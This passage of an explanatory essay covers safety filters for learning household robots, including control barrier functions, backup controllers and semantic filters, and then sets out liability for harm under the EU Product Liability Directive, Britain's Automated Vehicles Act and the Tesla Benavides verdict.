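Filters suit machines that adapt. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial for engineers, that a filter works the same way whatever the main controller does, so engineers don't have to verify it again when that controller changes. The daughter could teach the robot a new way to carry tea every week, and the evidence about the filter would still hold. Hobbs and colleagues add that even with a filter, engineers need some confidence in the main controller.

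### Making the smallest correction

Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.3 metres from the woman while it moves around her home. Like a factory robot's protective stop, a filter has to act before the robot reaches this limit. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour, when no brakes could stop it in time. An action that breaks no limit now can still make a later failure unavoidable, and *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

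A control barrier function solves this by slowing the robot as it nears the limit. Engineers choose a function *h* that is positive when the robot is within the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The filter accepts only actions that satisfy this condition:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

Here d*h*/d*t* is how fast the safety margin *h* changes, and the rate constant α sets how quickly the robot may use that margin up. In the example, *h* is the distance to the woman, *d*, minus 0.3 metres. If she stands still and the robot approaches at speed *v*, the margin shrinks at speed *v*, so the condition becomes:

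*v* ≤ α(*d* − 0.3)

At a distance of 0.8 metres, with a rate constant of 1 per second, the robot may approach at no more than 0.5 metres per second.

| Distance to the woman | Highest approach speed |
|---|---|
| 1.3 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.8 m | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.4 m | 0.1 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0 |

From all the actions that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to what the learned controller proposed:

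minimise ‖*u* − *u*ₗ‖² subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

The learned controller proposes the action *u*ₗ, and the robot takes the action *u*. When the robot is 0.8 metres away, the filter leaves a proposed approach speed of 0.4 metres per second unchanged, but reduces a proposed 0.8 metres per second to 0.5. It does not change sideways movement, so the robot can still steer around her.

The robot never crosses the limit if the mathematical model is right and the hardware can brake as hard as the model requires. With α at 1, a robot that starts at 0.8 metres has to brake at no more than 0.5 m/s². With α at 4, it could approach at 2 metres per second, but it would then have to brake at 8 m/s², like a car in an emergency stop, which would spill the tea.

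People also move. If the woman walks towards the robot at 0.6 metres per second from 0.8 metres away, the robot has to back away at 0.1 metres per second, which it can't do with a wall behind it. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists up-to-date estimates of the robot's situation as one of a filter's requirements. If the camera image is half a second old, someone walking at 1.6 metres per second has covered the whole 0.8 metres since it was taken.

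A filter can correct a person's actions as well as a machine's. *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes one for assisted motor racing that changes the human driver's actions as little as possible. In the invented car, *h* could be the gap to the vehicle ahead minus the distance the car travels in 1.5 seconds. At 30 metres per second, the car would then stay at least 45 metres back, even if it had learned that its driver prefers 24. But the formula only guarantees that a car which starts within the limit will stay there. If another driver cuts in 20 metres ahead, the car is outside the limit and needs a separate rule for reopening the gap without braking so hard that someone hits it from behind.

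### Handing control to a backup

Instead of correcting each action, a monitor can switch to a simple controller that engineers trust. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule for this design, known as Simplex:

*u* = *u*ₗ if the predicted next state is safe, and *u* = *u*ᵦ otherwise

The backup controller's action is *u*ᵦ. "Safe" here means that the machine can stay within its limits from then on, which is hard to work out directly. Many monitors therefore rehearse the backup in simulation. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, review several ways of doing this. For the tea robot, a basic version would work like this:

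1. The learned controller proposes a movement.
2. The monitor simulates that movement for a short interval, followed by the backup, such as a gentle stop.
3. It checks that the whole simulated path stays within the limits and ends somewhere the robot can safely remain.
4. If the path passes, the robot makes the movement and the monitor repeats the check. If it fails, the backup takes over immediately.

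The backup should work when the monitor calls on it, because the previous check showed that it would work from that point.

This design interrupts the robot more often than it needs to. Suppose the robot is moving at 1 metre per second and needs half a metre to stop gently, the limit is 0.55 metres ahead, and the monitor checks every tenth of a second. By the next check the robot would have only 0.45 metres left, so the monitor stops it now, even if the learned controller was about to turn away. Kim and colleagues attribute the problem to the monitor testing whether the backup would work after an action rather than whether the action itself would turn out safe. A method called gatekeeper reduces these interruptions by also testing later handovers, so it could let the robot turn first if a stop after the turn would be safe.

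The monitor also needs a rule for when to give control back to the learned part. *Physical AI* warns about excessive switching. A robot that returned control as soon as it had a centimetre to spare could lurch back and forth while carrying a full cup.

An automatic backup can save someone who can't respond, as an F-16 incident showed in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and his aircraft dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor shouted over the radio three times. Hobbs and colleagues recount that an automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. A home robot's filter can also act without the user's help. But the aircraft's backup had to avoid only the ground, which doesn't move, while a robot's filter has to deal with many hazards in a kitchen, several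 of which do move.

### When touching is the task

A distance limit prevents some kinds of care. The permitted approach speed is zero at 0.3 metres from the woman, so the robot could never bring a spoon to her mouth or pull a sleeve over her arm. Engineers would have to use other limits instead.

Suppose they limit the force on her lip to 5 newtons and define *h* as 5 minus the current force, *F*. Pressing at speed *v* against something with stiffness *k* raises the force by *kv* each second, so the barrier condition becomes:

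*kv* ≤ α(5 − *F*)

If the force is already 1 newton, the stiffness is 1,000 newtons per metre and α is 1 per second, the spoon may press forward at up to 4 millimetres per second. Against something ten times stiffer, the limit is 0.4 millimetres per second. These values are illustrative, but they show that the filter needs data on whether the spoon is about to touch a lip or a tooth.

Limiting force alone isn't enough to keep a person safe. A feeding robot can stay within its force limit and still bring scalding soup to someone's mouth, or offer another spoonful while they are still swallowing. A robot helping someone dress can twist their arm without touching it if a sleeve snags on their thumb. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* that protecting a person may depend jointly on distance, force, temperature and what the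 robot is holding.

A robot has to come closer than 0.3 metres even to hand over a cup, so at some point it must switch from the distance limit to a force limit. If the learned controller triggers the switch, a mistake in learning can turn the protection off. It is safer to use a fixed rule. For example, the robot could lift the distance limit for its arm only once its wheels have stopped and the arm is moving slowly.

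### Filters that take account of what objects are

A filter based only on shapes and distances would let a robot carry a full cup over a laptop. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter that also uses the meaning of a scene. Cameras map the objects on a table, and the system queries a language model, GPT-4o, about each one. For a cup of water near a laptop, the model's answers mean that the robot must not move the cup above the laptop, must approach the laptop more cautiously and must keep the cup upright. The filter turns the first two restrictions into barrier conditions. To make the robot more cautious, it uses a smaller rate function, which in one demonstration was a quarter of the normal one.

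The researchers tested the filter on a real robot arm that a person steered remotely. They recorded 40 movements with each of three set-ups and measured the share of time in which the arm broke a limit. Some of the results were:

| Objects on the table | Object held | No filter | Shapes only | Shapes and meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Dry sponge | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Books | Cup of water | 70% | 65% | 0% |
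| Laptop and books | Lit candle | 65% | 51% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel | Knife | 49% | 31% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column mean only that the filter enforced the rules it had, which may not have covered every danger. In a separate test on more than 50 known constraints, the language model found 99% of them, but only 60% of the rules it proposed were correct. Missing a rule is usually worse than adding an unnecessary one, so the model erred in the safer direction. However, the researchers had adjusted their questions until the model did well on this test. Also, nothing in the table-top scenes moved unless the robot moved it.

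Brunke and colleagues implemented the instruction to keep the cup upright as a penalty rather than a strict limit, so that the filter would be less likely to have no permitted action. The penalty made the arm rotate much more slowly, but it couldn't guarantee that the tea wouldn't spill.

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, a newer system that works out its rules while the robot moves around a place it has never seen. A model that handles both pictures and language processes the robot's camera images. If they show a wet-floor sign, the model can mark the area around the sign as unsafe. Other software finds the sign in the image and draws the area's boundary on a map, and a barrier condition keeps the robot outside it.

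In 60 simulated runs, half of them with a goal that would lead the robot into danger, CORE did the right thing 95% of the time. A version that wrote its rules before seeing the place did so 55% of the time. In 30 laboratory trials with Spot, a four-legged robot, CORE correctly handled 13 of 15 dangerous tasks and 13 of 15 harmless ones, or 86.6% overall. An ordinary obstacle-avoiding filter prevented none of the dangerous movements.

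CORE failed when the model misjudged the situation, or when the software misidentified something or put the boundary in the wrong place. None of the failures came from the part that enforces the boundary. The model was also slow, taking 4.1 seconds on average to produce its rules. A robot moving at 0.5 metres per second travels about two metres in that time. Ravichandran and colleagues calculated that at least 90% of journeys would be safe, if their estimate of the model's reliability is right. That guarantee would still permit one unsafe trip a day for a robot that makes ten.

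### Limits that users teach

A maker could instead let people show the robot where the limits are. *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt, called SECURE. A person first guides the robot's arm through a task. She then demonstrates what she considers nearly dangerous, for example by moving her own arm too close to the stationary robot or tilting its cup too far. A neural network learns a function *h* that is positive for the safe examples and negative for the nearly dangerous ones. When the robot works, the software samples many possible actions, keeps those that satisfy the barrier condition and looks for a safe action close to their average.

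The researchers first taught a robot to cut food with a knife while a person's arm was nearby. With SECURE, the robot never touched the arm in ten attempts and finished the task nine times. With two methods that lacked the learned limit, it touched the arm in every attempt. Twelve other people then taught the robot to serve coffee and defined their own limits. The robot's safety rating was highest, at 35.4 out of 42, when it learned the task from everyone and the limits from the individual. The rating was 35.3 when it learned both from everyone, and the study found no statistically significant differences. One participant said of the shared limits that "it felt like the robot was aiming the coffee cup to my face".

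SECURE's limit is itself learned, so it can be wrong. On a simple simulated problem with a known answer, its network classed 4.1% of unsafe states as safe. The researchers claim only "empirical" assurance, not an absolute guarantee. The method also assumes that every demonstration is safe, but a novice may give unsafe ones. If the daughter puts the cup too near the table edge while teaching, SECURE learns to treat that position as safe.

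### A filter can enforce the wrong rule

Tsai and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley argue that a filter can work as designed and still fail to protect anyone. They describe three ways this can happen.

The robot may misread the scene. In their example, someone asks a robot to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of a table. The robot's arm keeps well clear of the pitcher, so a distance limit permits the movement, but the cord drags the pitcher off the table. They cite CORE's 30 trials as evidence that such failures happen, since the remaining errors in those trials came from misunderstanding the scene or misplacing the boundary. They recommend that a robot look from another angle or ask when it can't see where the cord goes.

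A filter can also fail when its record of past events is missing or out of date. Suppose the robot brings the woman her morning tablet, and she takes it just before the phone rings. When the robot returns to the task, the table may look the same as before she took the tablet. A filter that checks only the present scene would allow a second tablet. Tsai and colleagues propose keeping a restriction in force until the robot has evidence that it no longer applies, even if the robot has moved on to another task. The locked tablet compartment suggested earlier could enforce such a restriction if it opened only once per scheduled dose.

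Finally, the filter may act too late for any safe response, or use a response that doesn't suit the load. In an experiment by Hynninen and Kyrki that the critique cites, a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, but the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the software accounted for the liquid, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the water tilted by 5.3 degrees. At a starting speed of 1 metre per second and with steady braking, the gentler stop would need about 7 centimetres more distance. A filter that calculates its stopping distance for an empty cup would brake too late to avoid hitting the person without spilling the water.

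The critique reports no experiments of its own, and its household scenes are thought experiments, so they don't show how often filters would fail in real homes. But the first and third failures have some support from real robots, and a better controller wouldn't necessarily remove them. Tsai and colleagues point out that a robot will sometimes reach the limit of its ability while holding something hot. It should then be able to abandon the delivery safely, for example by putting the drink down away from the person.

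This argument is weaker against limits that depend on a direct measurement, such as the force in the robot's motors, the temperature of the tea or the hours since the last tablet. A maker should therefore put the worst hazards behind limits that the robot can measure directly, and use filters that interpret scenes as an extra layer.

### Should users be able to change the limits?

People differ in how close or how fast a robot can come before they feel unsafe. *User-specific, Adaptable Safety Controllers Facilitate User Adoption in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Prabhakar and Billard, 2022) proposes learning a safety filter from each user's ratings. The user would watch demonstrations, such as a robot tossing an object slowly or quickly, and label each one by how safe it seemed. As she came to trust the robot, she could change the labels, and the software would relax the limit. To save her time,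 the software would ask mainly about cases near the boundary between safe and unsafe.

Their reason is that people stop using a robot that frightens them or one so cautious that it gets nothing done. This is a good argument for letting people adjust something, but the proposal included no experiment, and comfort is a poor guide to danger. The driver in the earlier example is comfortable with a gap too short for her to brake in, and every uneventful trip may increase her trust in it. A person with dementia may not fear a hazard she no longer recognises.

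Prabhakar and Billard partly answer this by suggesting that the personal filter could work alongside existing ones. The combined margin would be the smaller of the two:

*h* = min(*h*ₘ, *h*ᵤ)

Here *h*ₘ comes from the maker's limit and *h*ᵤ from the user's. If the maker requires 0.3 metres and the woman wants 0.6, the robot keeps 0.6 metres away. If her grandson wants 0.1, it still keeps 0.3. Users can make the robot more cautious than the maker requires, but not less cautious.

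Extra caution can still cause problems. If a user sets the minimum distance to one metre, the robot may be unable to hand her a cup of tea, and she may have to get up and fetch it herself. Two reasonable limits can also conflict. In a narrow hallway, a robot that must stay 0.6 metres from the user and 0.1 metres from the wall may have no permitted way past her, and may block her route to the bathroom. The maker needs to decide in advance which limit takes priority.

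Some people in the house should have more power than others to change a limit. Tsai and colleagues suggest giving the robot its task and its safety requirements through separate inputs, with a record of who set each requirement and who may change it. A guest could ask for tea, but that request couldn't change a rule the homeowner had set. The researchers don't yet know whether a learned model would keep tasks and safety requirements separate after further training, so they add a check outside the model.

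Some people will reasonably want a looser limit. A woman who has drunk hot tea all her life may find it patronising when a robot refuses to serve it above 60 °C, and the risk is mostly her own. The maker could offer a higher temperature that it has tested with a spill-proof cup, and let her choose it deliberately. A driver shouldn't have the same freedom to shorten a following gap, because a shorter gap also puts the people in the car ahead at risk.

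## Who is responsible when learned behaviour causes harm?

Even good limits won't prevent every accident. Suppose the woman's robot spills hot tea in her lap and scalds her. The maker supplied the software that learns from demonstrations. The daughter taught the robot to carry tea to her mother's chair, and for a week it did so safely. Then the visiting carer guided the robot's arm closer so that the woman wouldn't have to lean forward. The robot combined the two lessons into a path that took the cup over her lap, where the cup caught on the armrest.

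Nobody chose that path. The maker had never tested it, the daughter's version had worked, and the carer had moved the arm only a few centimetres.

### Why fault is hard to assign

In most legal systems, an injured person can claim compensation from someone who failed to take reasonable care. Some American judges test this with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Someone is negligent if:

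*B* < *P* × *L*

Here *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose a better lid costs €5 per robot, and without it one robot in 1,000 causes a €20,000 burn. The expected loss is €20 per robot, so the maker was negligent to leave out the lid. The formula is much harder to apply to the daughter. She had no way to estimate *P*, because the dangerous path didn't exist when she gave her lesson.

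Traditional product law doesn't help much either, because it requires a defect that was present when the maker sold the product. The European Parliament pointed out in 2017 that ordinary liability rules work poorly for robots that learn from their own experience, according to Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026). The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025, so the EU relies mainly on a revised law on defective products.

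### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) applies to products first put on the market after 8 December 2026. The EU corrected the original wording, "after 9 December", because it left products first put on the market on 9 December under neither the old law nor the new one.

Under the Directive, the woman would have to show that the robot was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users and the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale.

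According to the explanatory recitals in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. The maker can't avoid liability by showing that nobody programmed the movement.

Software counts as a product, and a product stays within the maker's control for as long as the maker can send it updates. This changes who answers for what happens after sale:

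| Change after sale | Who is liable if it makes the product defective |
|---|---|
| The maker sends a faulty update | The maker |
| The maker fails to send an update needed for safety | The maker, but not if the owner failed to install one that it sent |
| The robot learns something dangerous through the maker's software | The maker |
| A business substantially modifies the robot outside the maker's control, then supplies it to others | The business, as if it had made the robot |

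A daughter who teaches her mother's robot wouldn't become its manufacturer, because she isn't supplying it commercially. A care agency that retrained robots and rented them out might become one. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* suggests that training an AI system with one's own data could count as a substantial modification. But a maker that sells a robot with a teaching feature has arguably consented to the teaching, which would keep the change within the maker's control.

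Learning can amount to a substantial modification. If it does, the law treats the robot as newly marketed on the day of the change, and the ten-year period for bringing claims starts again. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* adds that a modification may bring an older product under the new rules. Learning to lift a person might qualify as substantial if the maker's risk assessment hadn't foreseen it, but moving a cup by 5 cm would hardly do so. If a robot changes ten times a day, the parties to a claim could dispute at length which change was substantial.

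### What the maker can argue

A maker normally escapes liability if it proves that the defect probably arose after sale. The Directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software within the maker's control, and its recitals specifically mention machine-learning algorithms.

The development-risk defence is more promising for the maker, which must prove that even the most advanced scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product couldn't have revealed the defect. The maker might argue that nobody could have predicted this particular path. That argument should usually fail, because the defect is better described as software that lets a robot swing hot tea over someone's lap, and researchers have known for years that robots can learn badly from demonstrations. No court has yet decided the point under the new rules.

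The maker can't protect itself with a contract term saying that owners teach the robot at their own risk. Listing every danger in the manual doesn't protect it either, because a warning doesn't make a defective product safe.

The maker may owe the mother less if she was partly at fault. It can't reduce what it owes her by blaming the daughter or the carer, unless the law treats the mother as responsible for them. Suppose the burn costs €20,000 and a court attributes 50% of it to the defect, 30% to the daughter and 20% to the mother's carelessness. The mother could claim €16,000 from the maker. Whether the maker could then recover €6,000 from the daughter depends on national law.

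### What the injured person has to prove

The woman still has to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, which would be very difficult if she had to explain how the robot learned. The Directive makes this easier. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence and to present it in an understandable form. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. It also presumes this if the robot obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury.

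When a case is still excessively difficult to prove because of its technical complexity, an injured person needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The court then presumes it. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity, and the injured person wouldn't have to explain the system's inner workings. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

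### Which countries have adopted the rules

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by late summer, and twelve other countries had drafts. Germany, one of the twelve, published its act on 27 October, as A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports. Ireland hadn't published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

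If a country is late in putting the Directive into national law, an injured person generally can't enforce it directly against a private company and has to rely on the older national law. National laws also differ. Finland excludes the development-risk defence, while Germany keeps it for most products. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have drafted a less demanding version of the "excessive difficulties" test, which may conflict with the Directive.

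### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, rather than the person in the driving seat, responsible for how an authorised self-driving car drives. The government can authorise a car as self-driving if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. Every authorised car must have a responsible company, called the "authorised self-driving entity". Regulators can fine the company or suspend the authorisation.

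The person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge". While the self-driving feature is on, she cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives, for example if it runs a red light. She keeps other duties, such as insuring the car, and becomes responsible for the driving again once the car has signalled her to take over and she has had time to respond.

Under a separate 2018 law on compensation, the insurer pays injured people first and can then claim from whoever was at fault, including the maker. This would be a good model for home robots too, because victims would be paid before the companies resolve their dispute over what the machine learned.

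None of this protects the driver in the hypothetical example, because her car has only driver assistance. She remains responsible for the 0.8-second gap even though the car set it.

The Act also isn't fully in force yet. Parliament passed it in May 2024, but most of it depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government announced that it would allow pilot self-driving taxi and bus services from spring 2026 and planned to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

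### The Benavides verdict

In a Florida case, a jury divided fault between a driver and a carmaker. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

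In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to the Chinese technology outlet 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), which cites Electrek. The $43 million was Tesla's third of roughly $129 million in total compensation.

Under the EU's rules, by contrast, Tesla would owe the victims full compensation if a court found the car defective. McGee's recklessness wouldn't reduce that amount, because he was a third party to the victims' claim against Tesla. The Directive doesn't provide for punitive damages, however.

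Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, arguing that McGee's recklessness caused the crash and that the car had no defect (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The victims' side replies that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to cancel the verdict or cap the punitive damages at three times the compensation, a cap that would cut the total to about $172 million. The appeal was still pending in November 2026.

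The case is mainly about foreseeable misuse, since a carmaker can expect some drivers to reach for their phones. It doesn't settle who is responsible for harm caused by personalisation, because Autopilot hadn't learned its behaviour from McGee.

### Should people who teach a machine share the blame?

One argument for making the maker pay is that only the maker can decide what the robot is able to learn. The German government makes a similar point in its draft law, summarised in the Bundestag's *Erste Lesung zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), that makers that can send updates can still prevent defects after the product leaves the factory. A maker can also spread the cost across all its robots. If one robot in 1,000 causes a €20,000 injury each year, the cost is €20 per robot per year, whereas a single claim could ruin the daughter.

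The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups argued in the Tesla appeal that heavy liability discourages useful products (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). Lawyers who represent injured people replied that liability gives companies a reason to build safer ones (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both effects are plausible. A maker facing claims might stop its robots from learning anything, in which case the woman would lose a robot that adapts to her reach, or it might limit learning to a tested range.

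Kang (2026) reports in *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict* that a manufacturers' association objects that the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving. It seems unfair to make a careful manufacturer pay for whatever an owner does. If owners shared liability, they might also teach their systems more carefully.

However, people can only avoid dangers they recognise. The novices in Richter and colleagues' experiment doubted that they understood their robot. The threat of a fine won't make someone teach a robot better if she can't tell what it has learned. It may instead lead her to hide what she taught it, and then the maker won't hear about the fault.

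Foreseeable misuse offers a reasonable place to draw the line:

| What someone did | Could the maker expect it? | Who should bear the cost |
|---|---|---|
| The daughter taught a path too close to her mother | Yes | The maker |
| The mother, who has dementia, kept asking for hotter tea | Yes | The maker |
| A trained care worker ignored a clear warning about that exact movement | Partly | The maker and the care agency |
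| A grandson installed software to remove the force limit | Possibly, but he defeated a safeguard on purpose | Mainly the grandson, unless the limit was too easy to remove |

This puts most of the cost on the maker without excusing everyone else. The Directive comes close to this, since foreseeable use includes mistakes from lack of concentration and the predictable behaviour of groups such as children. But if the mother taught the robot the path herself, a court might find it defective because makers should expect such mistakes, then reduce her compensation because she made one. Courts should be slow to reduce compensation in this way for people who have had no training.

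### What records a court would need

A court can't apply any of these rules without knowing what the robot learned, when and from whom.

| Record | What it helps a court decide |
|---|---|
| Software version and the date of each update | Whether an update changed the movement |
| Learned settings before and after each lesson | Which lesson made the path dangerous |
| Who gave each lesson, and how | Whether the teacher was the victim, a relative or a professional |
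| What the robot told people afterwards | Whether they could have known about the danger |
| Limits in force, and actions that a safety filter blocked | Whether the maker's safeguards worked |
| Sensor data from around the time of the injury | What happened |

Engineers could use the saved settings to rebuild each version of the robot and simulate the same delivery 1,000 times with each. Suppose the robot spills twice with its factory routine, four times with only the daughter's lesson, five times with only the carer's correction and 60 times with both. Removing either lesson would prevent almost all the spills, so both people helped cause them, though neither did anything very dangerous alone. Good records can show this, but they don't determine how to divide the blame. They would also show that the maker allowed a combination it hadn't tested.

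Makers have to keep the records for longer than the one year that the Machinery Regulation requires for some safety data. An injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and can generally bring a claim up to ten years after the product went on sale. A maker could therefore lawfully delete the data before a claim arrives. It should keep the learned settings for ten years, since they take up little space, and save the sensor data whenever someone reports an injury.

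It also matters who holds the data. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that Tesla had said it couldn't find key data from the Benavides crash, and that a specialist working for the victims then recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla denied hiding it deliberately. Keeping a sealed copy on the robot that neither the maker nor the family could alter would reduce such disputes.

Germany's new act goes further than the Directive by letting courts order disclosure from third parties such as software suppliers. A&O Shearman explains that an independent expert can examine source code or training data without the other side seeing it, at least at first. That protects trade secrets, but the woman's privacy is also at risk, because the maker can ask a court for relevant evidence she holds, which might include video from her home. If the robot recorded each lesson as a change in its settings,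 with the teacher's name and the time, the court could get much of what it needs without the robot keeping months of video from her kitchen.
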